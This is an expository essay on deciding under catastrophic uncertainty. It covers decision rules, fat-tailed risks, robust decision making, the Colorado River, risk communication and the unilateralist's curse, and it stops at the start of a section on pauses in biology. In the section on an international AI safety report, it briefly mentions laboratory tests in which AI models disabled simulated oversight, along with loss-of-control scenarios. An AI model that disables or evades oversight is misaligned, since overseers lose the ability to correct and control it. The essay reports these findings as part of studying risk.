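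The break-even probability has risen from 0.025 percent to about 3 percent, which is between the two experts' estimates. Their disagreement now affects the decision, so the minister has a reason to pay for more research on the vaccine.

Maximin and minimax regret switch to release because the epidemic would be worse than a dangerous vaccine. They would switch even if the chance of an epidemic were one in a billion, since neither rule uses that probability. Their results also depend on guesses about the size of the loss. If the loss from delay during an epidemic were 9,000 instead of 12,000, the maximin choice would be delay, while the minimax regret choice would still be release.

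Minimax regret has a stranger defect, which is that adding an option the rule would never choose can change which of the other options it recommends. With the loss still at 9,000, a colleague might add the option of abandoning the vaccine, which is worth −12,000 if the epidemic comes and 0 otherwise. Abandonment has the largest maximum regret of the three, so the rule would not choose it. But adding it raises the maximum regret of release from 8,000 to 10,000, because the best available result if the vaccine is dangerous is now 0. The maximum regret of delay stays at 9,010, so the rule now recommends delay instead of release. A lobbyist could therefore change the government's decision by proposing an option that nobody wanted.

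### Does precaution forbid every option?

Sunstein designed his principle to avoid an objection he had raised against stronger versions of the precautionary principle, which is that they forbid every option, including doing nothing. If a plausible threat of serious harm is enough to prohibit an action, the government may not release a vaccine, because it might be dangerous, and may not delay it either, because an epidemic might come.

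Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, raises this problem. In a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014), Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh consider spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The spraying might disrupt the climate in unexpected ways, and stopping it suddenly might cause rapid warming. But they point out that "even a decision to do nothing is still a decision", and leaving global warming alone is also dangerous.

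Defenders of precaution reply that a careful version does not forbid everything. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin only against realistic threats, and only when three conditions hold: nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in a result they cannot accept. The original vaccine decision fits these conditions well, because the government gives up a gain of 2 to avoid a loss of 10,000. If delay can also end in catastrophe, no option guarantees an acceptable result, so Gardiner's principle does not apply and forbids neither option.

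Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, adds a test of consistency. A government may not justify a precaution with a version of the precautionary principle that would, by the same standard of evidence, also prohibit that precaution. Suppose researchers have watched the vaccine virus turn deadly in animals, while the epidemic is only imagined. If the standard requires a demonstrated mechanism, the danger from the vaccine meets it and the danger from the epidemic does not, so the government should delay vaccination.

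These replies show that precaution does not always forbid every option, but they help much less when there is good evidence for both catastrophes. The government then has to compare how likely and how bad the two are, which is the comparison precaution was meant to avoid. It can also look for an option that reduces both dangers, and this is often the best use of its time.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

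Expected value works for two catastrophes, but the expected loss can be infinite if losses have no upper limit. Suppose a dangerous vaccine could cause disasters of many sizes, and each one that is ten times worse is only five times less likely. A 1 percent chance of losing 10,000 adds 100 to the expected loss, a 0.2 percent chance of losing 100,000 adds 200, and a 0.04 percent chance of losing a million adds 400. The total grows without limit because the losses increase faster than their probabilities fall. If each larger disaster were 20 times less likely, the amounts would be 100, 50, 25 and so on, and the total would never exceed 200.

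Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that fat tails can overwhelm an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. By his dismal theorem, society's expected loss is infinite if the probabilities, people's aversion to loss, and the size of the possible losses meet certain conditions.

The probabilities must have a fat tail, and Weitzman thought that uncertainty about the right model would produce one. Someone who knows the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve exactly would put the chance that the next observation is more than five standard deviations above the mean at 1 in 3.5 million. If she has to estimate both from ten observations, the chance is about 1 in 2,000, because the true standard deviation may be larger than her estimate. More data would thin the tail, but nobody can collect many observations of a planet warming by 10 degrees.

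The theorem also assumes that harm grows without limit as people's consumption falls towards zero. For example, each halving of consumption might do twice as much harm as the one before. With a fat enough tail, each further halving eventually becomes almost as likely as the one before, so the expected harm keeps rising as more halvings are included. Finally, the theorem assumes that consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero. If even the worst disaster leaves people with some minimum amount, the expected harm is finite.

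William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, accepted that the choice of distribution matters a great deal. But his paper *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which fail in a wide range of cases. He objected mainly to its assumption about harm. In a passage quoted by the energy blog MasterResource, he says that a society that fit this assumption would pay unlimited amounts to prevent an infinitesimal probability of zero consumption. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he calculated that the theorem implies a willingness to spend $10 trillion to avoid a 1 in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike. That would value the loss at more than 8 billion years of today's world output, and nobody behaves as if it were worth that much.

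Weitzman agreed that an analyst can remove the infinity by setting a limit on the possible loss, but replied that the result then depends on the limit she chooses. In the vaccine example, the expected loss is 700 if the largest possible loss is a million and 6,300 if it is a billion, and no data can establish which limit is right. This reply seems correct, and it is more useful than the theorem itself. An analyst who reports an expected loss from a catastrophe should also report the limit she used and how changing it affects the result.

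Researchers have not settled whether Weitzman's theorem holds in real climate models. Anthoff and Tol (2021) tested three models. Two did not support the theorem, and the third did if harm in the distant future counted nearly as much as harm today. They also analyzed published estimates and could not rule the theorem out.

Even where the theorem holds, it does not show that the government should spend everything on prevention. If release and delay both have infinite expected loss, the minister cannot rank them by expected value and needs some other reason to prefer one.

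### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

A similar problem arises when every number is finite. Suppose a stranger tells the minister that unless she releases the vaccine today, he will cause a disaster worth −10¹⁵. She thinks there is one chance in a trillion that he can do it. The threat adds an expected loss of 1,000 to delay, while the expert at 1 percent thought delay was better than release by only 78, so she releases the vaccine if she follows expected value. If she thinks he is even less likely to be telling the truth, he can name a larger disaster.

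Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him larger and larger rewards.

One answer is that the stranger might just as easily cause the disaster if she does release the vaccine, so the two possibilities cancel. Ord and colleagues gave the same answer about dropping a pencil. This answer works only if the two probabilities are almost exactly equal. A difference of one in 10 trillion is worth 100, which is more than 78, and nobody can judge probabilities that finely.

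Another answer, which governments already use, is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 per year, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). A threshold keeps officials from having to act on far-fetched threats from strangers, and it keeps the list of risks short enough to read. But a danger just under the UK threshold has about a 0.1 percent chance of occurring over a century, and if it would kill everyone in Britain, about 69 million people, it amounts to nearly 700 expected deaths a year.

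Small risks also add up. If a country approves 1,000 projects, each with an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about half a percent. An official who applied the threshold to each project separately would have ignored this combined risk. She could apply it to the whole programme instead, but somebody has to decide which projects count as one programme, and a developer would prefer to have his project judged alone.

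The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that no theory escapes this problem without a serious drawback. Imagine a treatment that is certain to save 1,000 lives. Someone repeatedly offers to exchange the current treatment for one that would save ten times as many people, but with 99.9 percent of the current chance of working. Each exchange looks excellent, but after 10,000 of them, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 22,000. To avoid this result, a person must at some point turn down a tenfold gain to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of success, or else reject the principle that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

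Beckstead and Ord argue that the expected harm from even an extremely small risk of extinction can be unacceptable, but they want governments to act on risks that meet a baseline of scientific plausibility. The stranger's threat doesn't meet it, because he describes no way of carrying it out. Scientists can be wrong about what is plausible, though, as happened with polywater. None of this is a reason to dismiss a risk of 1 percent, since people insure their houses against much smaller risks.

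### Robust decision making

The rules discussed so far choose from a fixed list of options. In the early 2000s, Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, which also uses the analysis to improve the list. They looked for policies that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many plausible futures, rather than the best policy for one predicted future. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle that analysts and officials repeat until they settle on a policy. For the vaccine, the cycle might go like this.

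1. **List the policies.** The government starts with release and delay, and agrees on how to measure success.
2. **Run them over many futures.** Analysts calculate the result of each policy for different chances that the vaccine is dangerous and that an epidemic comes. A real study would vary many more things and use a computer model.
3. **Find where each policy fails.** Release does very badly if the vaccine has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Delay does badly if there is a 2 percent chance of an epidemic.
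4. **Revise the policies.** Delay fails because nobody can use the vaccine in an emergency. Someone therefore suggests testing it while keeping doses ready for emergency release. This is worth +6 if the vaccine is safe, since storage costs money. It is worth −2,500 if the vaccine is dangerous, since some doses might leak out, and −1,000 if the epidemic comes. The analysts run all three policies again.
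5. **Choose signs to watch.** The government monitors the trial for dangerous mutations and neighbouring countries for the epidemic disease, and decides beforehand what it will do if either appears.

| Chance that the vaccine is dangerous | Chance of an epidemic during tests | Release | Delay | Delay with doses ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 0 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 percent | 0 | −90 | −12 | −19 |
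| 20 percent | 0 | −1,992 | −394 | −495 |
| 0.01 percent | 2 percent | 9 | −232 | −14 |
| 1 percent | 2 percent | −90 | −252 | −39 |
| 20 percent | 2 percent | −1,992 | −634 | −515 |

The new policy is the best of the three in only two of the six futures, but it never falls more than 102 short of the best. Delay falls short by up to 241, and release by up to 1,598. The new policy also settles the dispute that arose when delay became dangerous. With a 2 percent chance of an epidemic, the experts whose estimates were 1 percent and 20 percent both prefer it, even though they still disagree about the vaccine.

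### The Colorado River

Water managers have used the method more than most. The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico, and nobody knows how much water it will carry as the climate warms. In a study finished in 2012, the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the main dams, worked with the states and RAND to test how the river's management would perform in 23,508 possible futures. These combined different river flows with six scenarios for demand and two for how the dams would operate.

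The analysts then searched the results for the conditions in which management failed. One aim was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. The lake risked falling below that level if the river's long-term flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought brought the average below 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so planners could take them seriously without believing any climate forecast.

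The study next tested four packages of measures, such as conservation, desalination and reuse of waste water. In the model, managers added a measure whenever the reservoirs or recent flows dropped below set levels. If the river's supply declined, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package that prioritized the environment cost about $5 billion and protected the lake less well. Later work found that in many of the driest futures, none of the packages would be enough. The states went ahead with measures that looked worthwhile in most futures.

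The drought continued, and when the Bureau of Reclamation drew up new rules for 2027 onwards, it again avoided probabilities, explaining that scientists do not agree on how likely the different river flows are. Its modellers simulated each set of rules with 400 sequences of river flow (Callihan, *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses*, 2026). The bureau's draft study, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), found several ways to balance water deliveries against storage if conditions improve. It also found that in critically dry futures, even unprecedented cuts in deliveries might not stabilise the reservoirs.

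The seven Colorado River states did not reach the kind of agreement that supporters of robust decision making hope for, in which people who disagree about the future still agree on a decision. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) records that they failed even after the Secretary of the Interior had called their governors together several times. By August the two main reservoirs held less water than at any time since 1963. The department adopted a ten-year framework on its own and expects to reset the operating rules every two years. Further consultation will begin if Lake Mead is likely to fall below 1,000 feet, or Lake Powell, the reservoir upstream, below 3,500.

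The short cycle and the warning levels match the method's recommendations for a river that nobody can predict. But the states were also arguing over how large the cuts should be and who should bear them. Arizona and California can use a model to see what happens to the lake if they take less water, but the results can't make either state willing to go first.

### A pilot for AI emergencies

Applications to AI are at a much earlier stage. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments' practice of preparing for AI crises by ranking risks by likelihood and impact fails when experts' forecasts differ so widely. They cite the UK, where pandemic influenza was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that spread through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did.

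The researchers instead asked what a government would need to be able to do in many crises. They collected four kinds of scenario: losing control of AI, and people using AI to seize power, carry out biological attacks, or carry out cyberattacks. Within each kind they varied three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and chose scenarios to cover the combinations rather than the most likely ones. They also listed 65 things a government might need to do, such as contain an AI system already in use. They then judged whether each action would help in each scenario, whether a government could do it without preparation, whether anything could replace it, and what side effects it would have.

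Mengesha and colleagues compared the actions under five decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of them, so a government might be able to start on these before deciding how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to change the course of a crisis, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and containing AI systems in use qualified in 32 percent. In some scenarios where humans lose control of AI, 12 of the 13 actions they rated were indispensable, and a government that could do 11 of them might still fail.

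These results are only a demonstration. The team did the rating themselves, covered 13 of the 65 actions, and gave each of those at most two ratings. The finding that coordination helps in nearly every crisis is unsurprising and gives a government little idea of what to fund. The finding about containment is more useful, if a larger group of raters confirms it, because a government cannot improvise the legal powers and technical access that containment requires.

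Other recent proposals for AI share this aim but have not been tested in a comparable way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises governments to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than optimise their plans around a single estimate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prioritise avoiding disaster over winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), and keep as many options open as it can.

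### Who chooses the futures?

Robust decision making still requires judgement about what is likely. If the vaccine analysts had left out the epidemic, simple delay would have been the best policy in two of the three remaining futures and nearly the best in the other. If they had added ten more futures with an epidemic, delay would have looked hopeless. Somebody decided to test a 2 percent chance of an epidemic but not a 50 percent chance, which is a judgement about probability even if nobody writes it down.

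Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a US list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which biased the list towards terrorist attacks. They admit that the choice of scenarios can bias their own method too. Without explicit weights, the most common kinds of scenario count for more, but adding weights means making predictions again. They recommend stating in advance which features will vary across the scenarios, so that critics can at least see what is missing. An analyst can also ask a hostile colleague to search for a future in which the recommended policy fails.

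Somebody must also decide what counts as failure. If the government calls a policy a failure whenever its expected loss is more than 100 above that of the best policy, keeping doses ready fails in one of the six futures. If the threshold is 150, it never fails. On the Colorado, a farmer who loses his water and an engineer who worries about the dam will choose different thresholds. A policy can also come close to the best available in every future and still be a disaster. In the worst future in the table, keeping doses ready is the best of the three policies, but its expected loss is 515. A minister who hears only that the policy is robust may not realise that the loss could be so large.

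## Reporting the risk to governments and the public

Suppose the minister in the vaccine example receives a summary that reads "Experts say the risk is 5%". She can't tell which outcome or period the figure covers, or how much the experts disagreed. She also can't tell whether the figure came from a large trial or an afternoon's discussion, or whether more testing would change it.

A usable version takes a paragraph. The details here are invented:

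> Ten experts estimated the chance that the vaccine virus will evolve into a form that kills at least 10,000 people by the end of 2035, if the government releases it this year and keeps the current monitoring rules. Their median estimate was 5 percent, with a range of 1 to 20 percent. The evidence is weak, consisting of two animal studies of related viruses. The experts disagree mainly about whether the virus would die out before it could change, which the planned trial would test. Most of them would lower their estimates to about 1 in 10,000 if the virus stays stable in the trial, and raise them to about 20 percent if it mutates.

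If no epidemic threatens, the minister can now delay release, because every estimate is well above the break-even probability of 1 in 4,000. She knows that a good trial result would justify release, because it would lower the probability to 1 in 10,000. She can also check that the figures are consistent, since that probability and the 20 percent expected after a bad result average 5 percent only if the experts expect a bad result about one time in four.

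The paragraph labels the range as one of individual estimates because readers could otherwise misread it. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* points out that "between 10 and 90 percent" could mean that every expert is unsure, or that some say 10 and others say 90. The minister may need more research if the experts are all unsure, but if they are divided, she should first ask them why.

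### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, keeps the probability of an outcome separate from the quality of the evidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scale for each. The likelihood scale has seven terms, from "virtually certain" (99 to 100 percent) to "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1 percent). For the confidence scale, IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high".

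One scale isn't enough to report both probability and confidence. Anyone can be highly confident that a tossed coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but someone who knows nothing about an event might also say 50 percent. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Geoffrey Irving's estimate of a 50 percent chance of extinction by AI would break this rule, because he offers it as a sign that the basic disputes are still open.

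The IPCC took time to separate the scales properly. Its 2007 report used the coin example, but also defined "very high confidence" as at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, as Hedberg quotes on his blog. In the same report, "very likely" meant more than 90 percent, so readers could easily confuse the two terms. The 2010 rules removed the odds from the confidence scale.

Under those rules, authors should normally have high confidence in a finding before they give a probability for it. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report that instead of a probability, and a panel on extinction by AI would probably have to do the same. The likelihood terms are also too coarse for rare catastrophes, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion. Mastrandrea and colleagues do encourage authors to give figures for improbable, severe outcomes when they can.

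### How people read "very unlikely"

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood the IPCC's probability terms. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and asked what probability the IPCC's authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, and about half of these could click to see the IPCC's definitions. The others saw a numerical range beside each term.

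| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, words only | Median reading, words and figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90 percent | 86 percent | 90 percent |
| Likely | Over 66 percent | 67 percent | 70 percent |
| Unlikely | Under 33 percent | 33 percent | 24 percent |
| Very unlikely | Under 10 percent | 33 percent | 17 percent |

Without the figures, the typical reader assigned the same probability to "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. Printing the figures reduced the share of interpretations outside the IPCC's range from 53 to 41 percent, while access to the definitions alone helped only a little. Even when shown "under 10 percent" or a narrower range, at least half the readers put "very unlikely" at 17 percent or more.

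Budescu later led a much larger study, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27 percent of those who saw only words understood them as the IPCC intended, compared with 40 percent of those who also saw numbers. Budescu suggested that people's opinions about the climate had influenced their answers, although the researchers had asked them to judge only what the authors meant. The numbers helped most with the most extreme terms, doubling the rate of correct readings, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

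N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no reason to change the format. He told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had raised a serious objection. But people who misread a term rarely know it. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication", in which everyone assumes that everyone else reads the term the same way.

Readers mostly overestimate the risk of a rare catastrophe when it is described in words, because they interpret extreme terms as closer to the middle of the scale. If a panel calls a 1 in 10,000 risk "very unlikely", the public may think it means 1 in 3. Budescu and colleagues recommend printing figures beside the words, with narrower ranges where the evidence allows. They also recommend defining the event precisely. One of their sentences was about a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation, and two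 readers could agree on "very unlikely" but disagree about what counts as large.

### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

In early 2009 a series of small tremors alarmed people in L'Aquila, a town in central Italy. On 31 March scientists and officials from the Major Risks Commission, which advised the government, met there to discuss the danger. Around the time of the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, told the public that there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving seismic pressure (DW, *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*). Six days after the meeting, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people and displaced 65,000, according to ANSA's *Earthquake scientists acquitted in L'Aquila ruling* (2014).

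The reason he gave was wrong, because it would take about 2,800 shocks of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3. A truthful message would still have been partly reassuring. Suppose the chance of a damaging earthquake is 1 in 100,000 in an ordinary week, and the tremors raise it a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000. An official could not truthfully say that there was no danger, but he could say that an earthquake this week is improbable though far more likely than usual, and that people in weak buildings might want to sleep elsewhere.

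Relatives of the dead said that such reassurances had persuaded people to stay indoors. In October 2012, after a 13-month trial, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two years more than the prosecutor had requested. Skeptical Inquirer's *Italian Court Acquits Six Convicted Seismologists* (2016) explains that the judge faulted them for a superficial risk assessment that had wrongly reassured residents. According to Physics World, he also blamed them for taking an "uncritical" part in a "media operation" that De Bernardinis's superior had ordered. Many news stories instead described the convictions as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do.

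At the 2014 appeal, the scientists' lawyers argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link to the deaths, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. One scientist's lawyer challenged anyone to find a word of reassurance in the minutes, according to an account reposted as MirTesen's *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*. Another lawyer said that speaking to the public was the officials' job. The court acquitted all six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two-year term. Italy's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals and his conviction in November 2015, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

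The final verdicts settled who committed a crime, but not how to prevent the miscommunication. If the defence was right, the scientists never said that the town was safe, yet residents heard that message presented as scientific advice and no expert body corrected it in time. A panel can prevent this by publishing its own short statement and agreeing beforehand who will correct an official who misstates it. Officials should be especially careful with reassurance, because a family that stays indoors on bad advice may die, when the precaution of sleeping outside would have meant at worst a bad night.

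### A British register and an international AI report

*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how the UK government scores 95 risks to the country. For each risk, officials exclude highly unlikely extremes and describe the worst plausible version that remains, called the "reasonable worst-case scenario". Otherwise, the government might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to a method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Panels of outside experts challenge the assessments. Each scenario then gets an impact score from 1 to 5 and one of five likelihood bands, which range from below 0.2 percent to above 25 percent.

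The UK government rates the impact of a new pandemic as catastrophic and gives it a 5 to 25 percent chance of happening within five years. It rates a national power failure as less likely but also catastrophic. Great Britain has never had one, but officials could learn from the 2025 outages across Spain and Portugal. For some severe events, the published chart includes error bars for both likelihood and impact, as in the Cabinet Office's *Civil nuclear accident* entry in an earlier edition.

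This format makes it easy to compare ordinary emergencies, but it works less well for extremely rare catastrophes. Even with the government's cut-off of 1 in 100,000 per year (about 1 in 20,000 over five years), the lowest likelihood band covers a fortyfold range. The impact scale stops at 5, so it has no higher score for a disaster that kills everyone. The government also assesses the likelihood of malicious attacks over two years instead of five, so an attack and an accident in the same band can differ 2.5-fold in their chance per year. It uses a separate method to assess AI, which it treats as a "chronic" risk, though officials must consider how AI could make events such as cyberattacks worse.

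Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) take almost the opposite approach in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated the report's advisers. Its section on loss of control gives no probability that AI systems will come to operate outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. It says that some experts find such scenarios implausible and others think them likely enough to deserve attention. They disagree about what AI systems will be able to do, whether the systems will tend to undermine control, and whether people will deploy them in settings where they could do so. For each question, Bengio and colleagues describe what evidence is missing and what exists, such as laboratory tests in which models disabled simulated oversight.

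Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma," in which acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. This is a fair account of the dispute, and a minister can use it to decide what research to fund. But the estimates of "some experts" and "others" could be 1 percent and 5 percent, or one in a million and 50 percent, and the difference would matter to her. Bengio and colleagues used forecasts for AI's future abilities, so they could also have printed the range of published estimates for loss of control, with each survey's exact question. They included evidence only up to December 2025, so their finding that current systems could not cause loss of control predates the break-in at Hugging Face.

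### Extinction estimates in the news

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had 164.8 million views within days, according to Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent "within the next decade".

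News reports soon dropped the number's qualifications. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributed it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed the period to "this decade", although the article below quoted Hubinger correctly. If a 10 percent risk is spread evenly over ten years, the chance by the end of 2030 is only about 4 percent. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* treated Hubinger's figure and one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "different numbers on the same claim", but Amodei's was for a catastrophe to civilisation, which people could survive.

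Even the original post left out most of what a minister would need. Hubinger did say that he was worried about future superintelligence and that present chatbots posed little risk of extinction. But his figure of "more than 10 percent" has no upper limit, and readers could not tell whether he was assuming that governments would intervene, how he had reached the number, or what would lower it. The post also did not show how much other researchers disagree. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 percent or more.

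Candour is still a good reason to state such numbers. Coxon accused executives of choosing sensible-sounding phrases for the press while expressing fear in private. If someone who builds AI believes there is a 10 percent chance that it will kill everyone, saying "We take safety seriously" would hide that belief. The public has a strong interest in knowing about it, even if it is mistaken.

Numbers also make risk estimates easier to compare than words do. A Politico poll found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a "moderate risk" of extinction from AI, according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, but one respondent may have meant 1 percent and another 30. Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent over ten years is about 5 percent over five, which would put extinction at the bottom of the UK register's likelihood band for a pandemic. A government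 that disagrees with him can say which part of this reasoning it rejects.

The case against giving a number is that "10 percent" looks like a measurement, and critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* suggests that inside a laboratory such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as they would a warning about an aircraft. However, a person who sincerely gives extinction a 10 percent chance out of ignorance should worry about it as much as someone who calculated that figure.

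Individuals should therefore be free to state their estimates, provided they label them as personal judgements and specify the outcome and date. An official panel should publish the full range of its members' estimates and rate the strength of the evidence separately. It should also write the sentence it expects newspapers to print, because otherwise someone else will. For the vaccine, that sentence might be "Ten experts put the chance of a deadly mutation by 2035 at between 1 and 20 percent, on weak evidence."

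## Deciding who may proceed, who checks and when to stop

Suppose ten laboratories could each take the same dangerous step, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With twenty laboratories it is 64 percent. Even if a panel estimates the risk well and reports it clearly, the most optimistic laboratory can still decide for everyone by going ahead.

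Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, everyone wants the common good. Each person estimates the value of an action with some random error but no bias, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action's true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, there is about an even chance that at least one person in a group of four will act. One of their real cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

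The curse is weaker when people make the same mistakes. If all ten laboratories rely on the same flawed safety study, they are all right or all wrong, so the chance that at least one proceeds falls back to 5 percent. Independent errors are good for a pooled estimate, but they also make it more likely that someone will act on a bad estimate.

### Deference and its price

The simplest remedy is for the laboratories to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This may fail if they don't know who the others are or still disagree afterwards.

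A laboratory can also correct for the curse on its own. Its decision matters only if the others hold back, so it should judge the step as if nine competent teams had already rejected it. Careful auction bidders lower their bids for the same reason, since the winner is usually whoever overestimated the value most. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that the curse does not automatically affect every group of agents. But few scientists could calculate the correction, which requires guessing how many other teams exist and how wrong they might be.

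The remaining remedy is for each laboratory to keep its own opinion but follow a shared rule when deciding whether to act. The laboratories could follow a law, hold a vote or let one of them decide for all. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the curse. The table compares some rules for the ten laboratories, assuming that each has a 5 percent chance of approving a dangerous step and a 30 percent chance of approving a valuable one that most of the field dislikes.

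| Rule | Chance that the dangerous step goes ahead | Chance that the valuable step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory may act | 40 percent | 97 percent |
| One laboratory, chosen in advance, decides | 5 percent | 30 percent |
| At least two must approve | 9 percent | 85 percent |
| At least six must approve | About 1 in 360,000 | 5 percent |

The last column gives the main objection to deference. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on this concession. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that people may remember the mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that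 scholars in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons.

Hardly any of history's mavericks could have killed a large part of humanity, so their record covers mistakes that the world survived. Requiring a second laboratory's approval seems reasonable for ordinary research, since it removes most of the danger and keeps most of the benefit. For a step that might kill millions, requiring a majority's approval is easier to defend.

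The same arithmetic leads to too much caution when any one party can block a step. If ten regulators must all approve a safe technology, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will reject it. Treaties that need every country's signature have this problem too.

### Warnings that spread the danger

Publication itself can be dangerous. An information hazard is true information that could cause harm if it spreads, and a warning about a new weapon may be one. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction of enormous power, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's own bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

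Publication is especially prone to the unilateralist's curse, because a single scientist can release the information and nobody can take it back. The first remedy for the curse, sharing the evidence so that everyone can judge it, may itself cause the harm the group is trying to prevent.

H5N1 bird flu research shows how late these decisions tend to come. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments on how the virus spreads between mammals, including experiments from Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam. Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference. The following March the board reversed its advice, voting 12 to 6 in support of publishing Fouchier's revised paper, and both papers appeared in full. Funders could have discussed publication before the experiments began, when there were no results to withhold and nobody's career depended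 on them.

Secrecy also protects people from embarrassment, so an independent reviewer needs to check any claim that information is too dangerous to publish. The reviewer can read the full report and say publicly whether the withheld parts would change its conclusions. The public can then learn that a danger exists, and roughly how serious it is, without learning how to cause it.

### Three pauses in biology

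Biologists have tried to stop or delay dangerous work at least three times.

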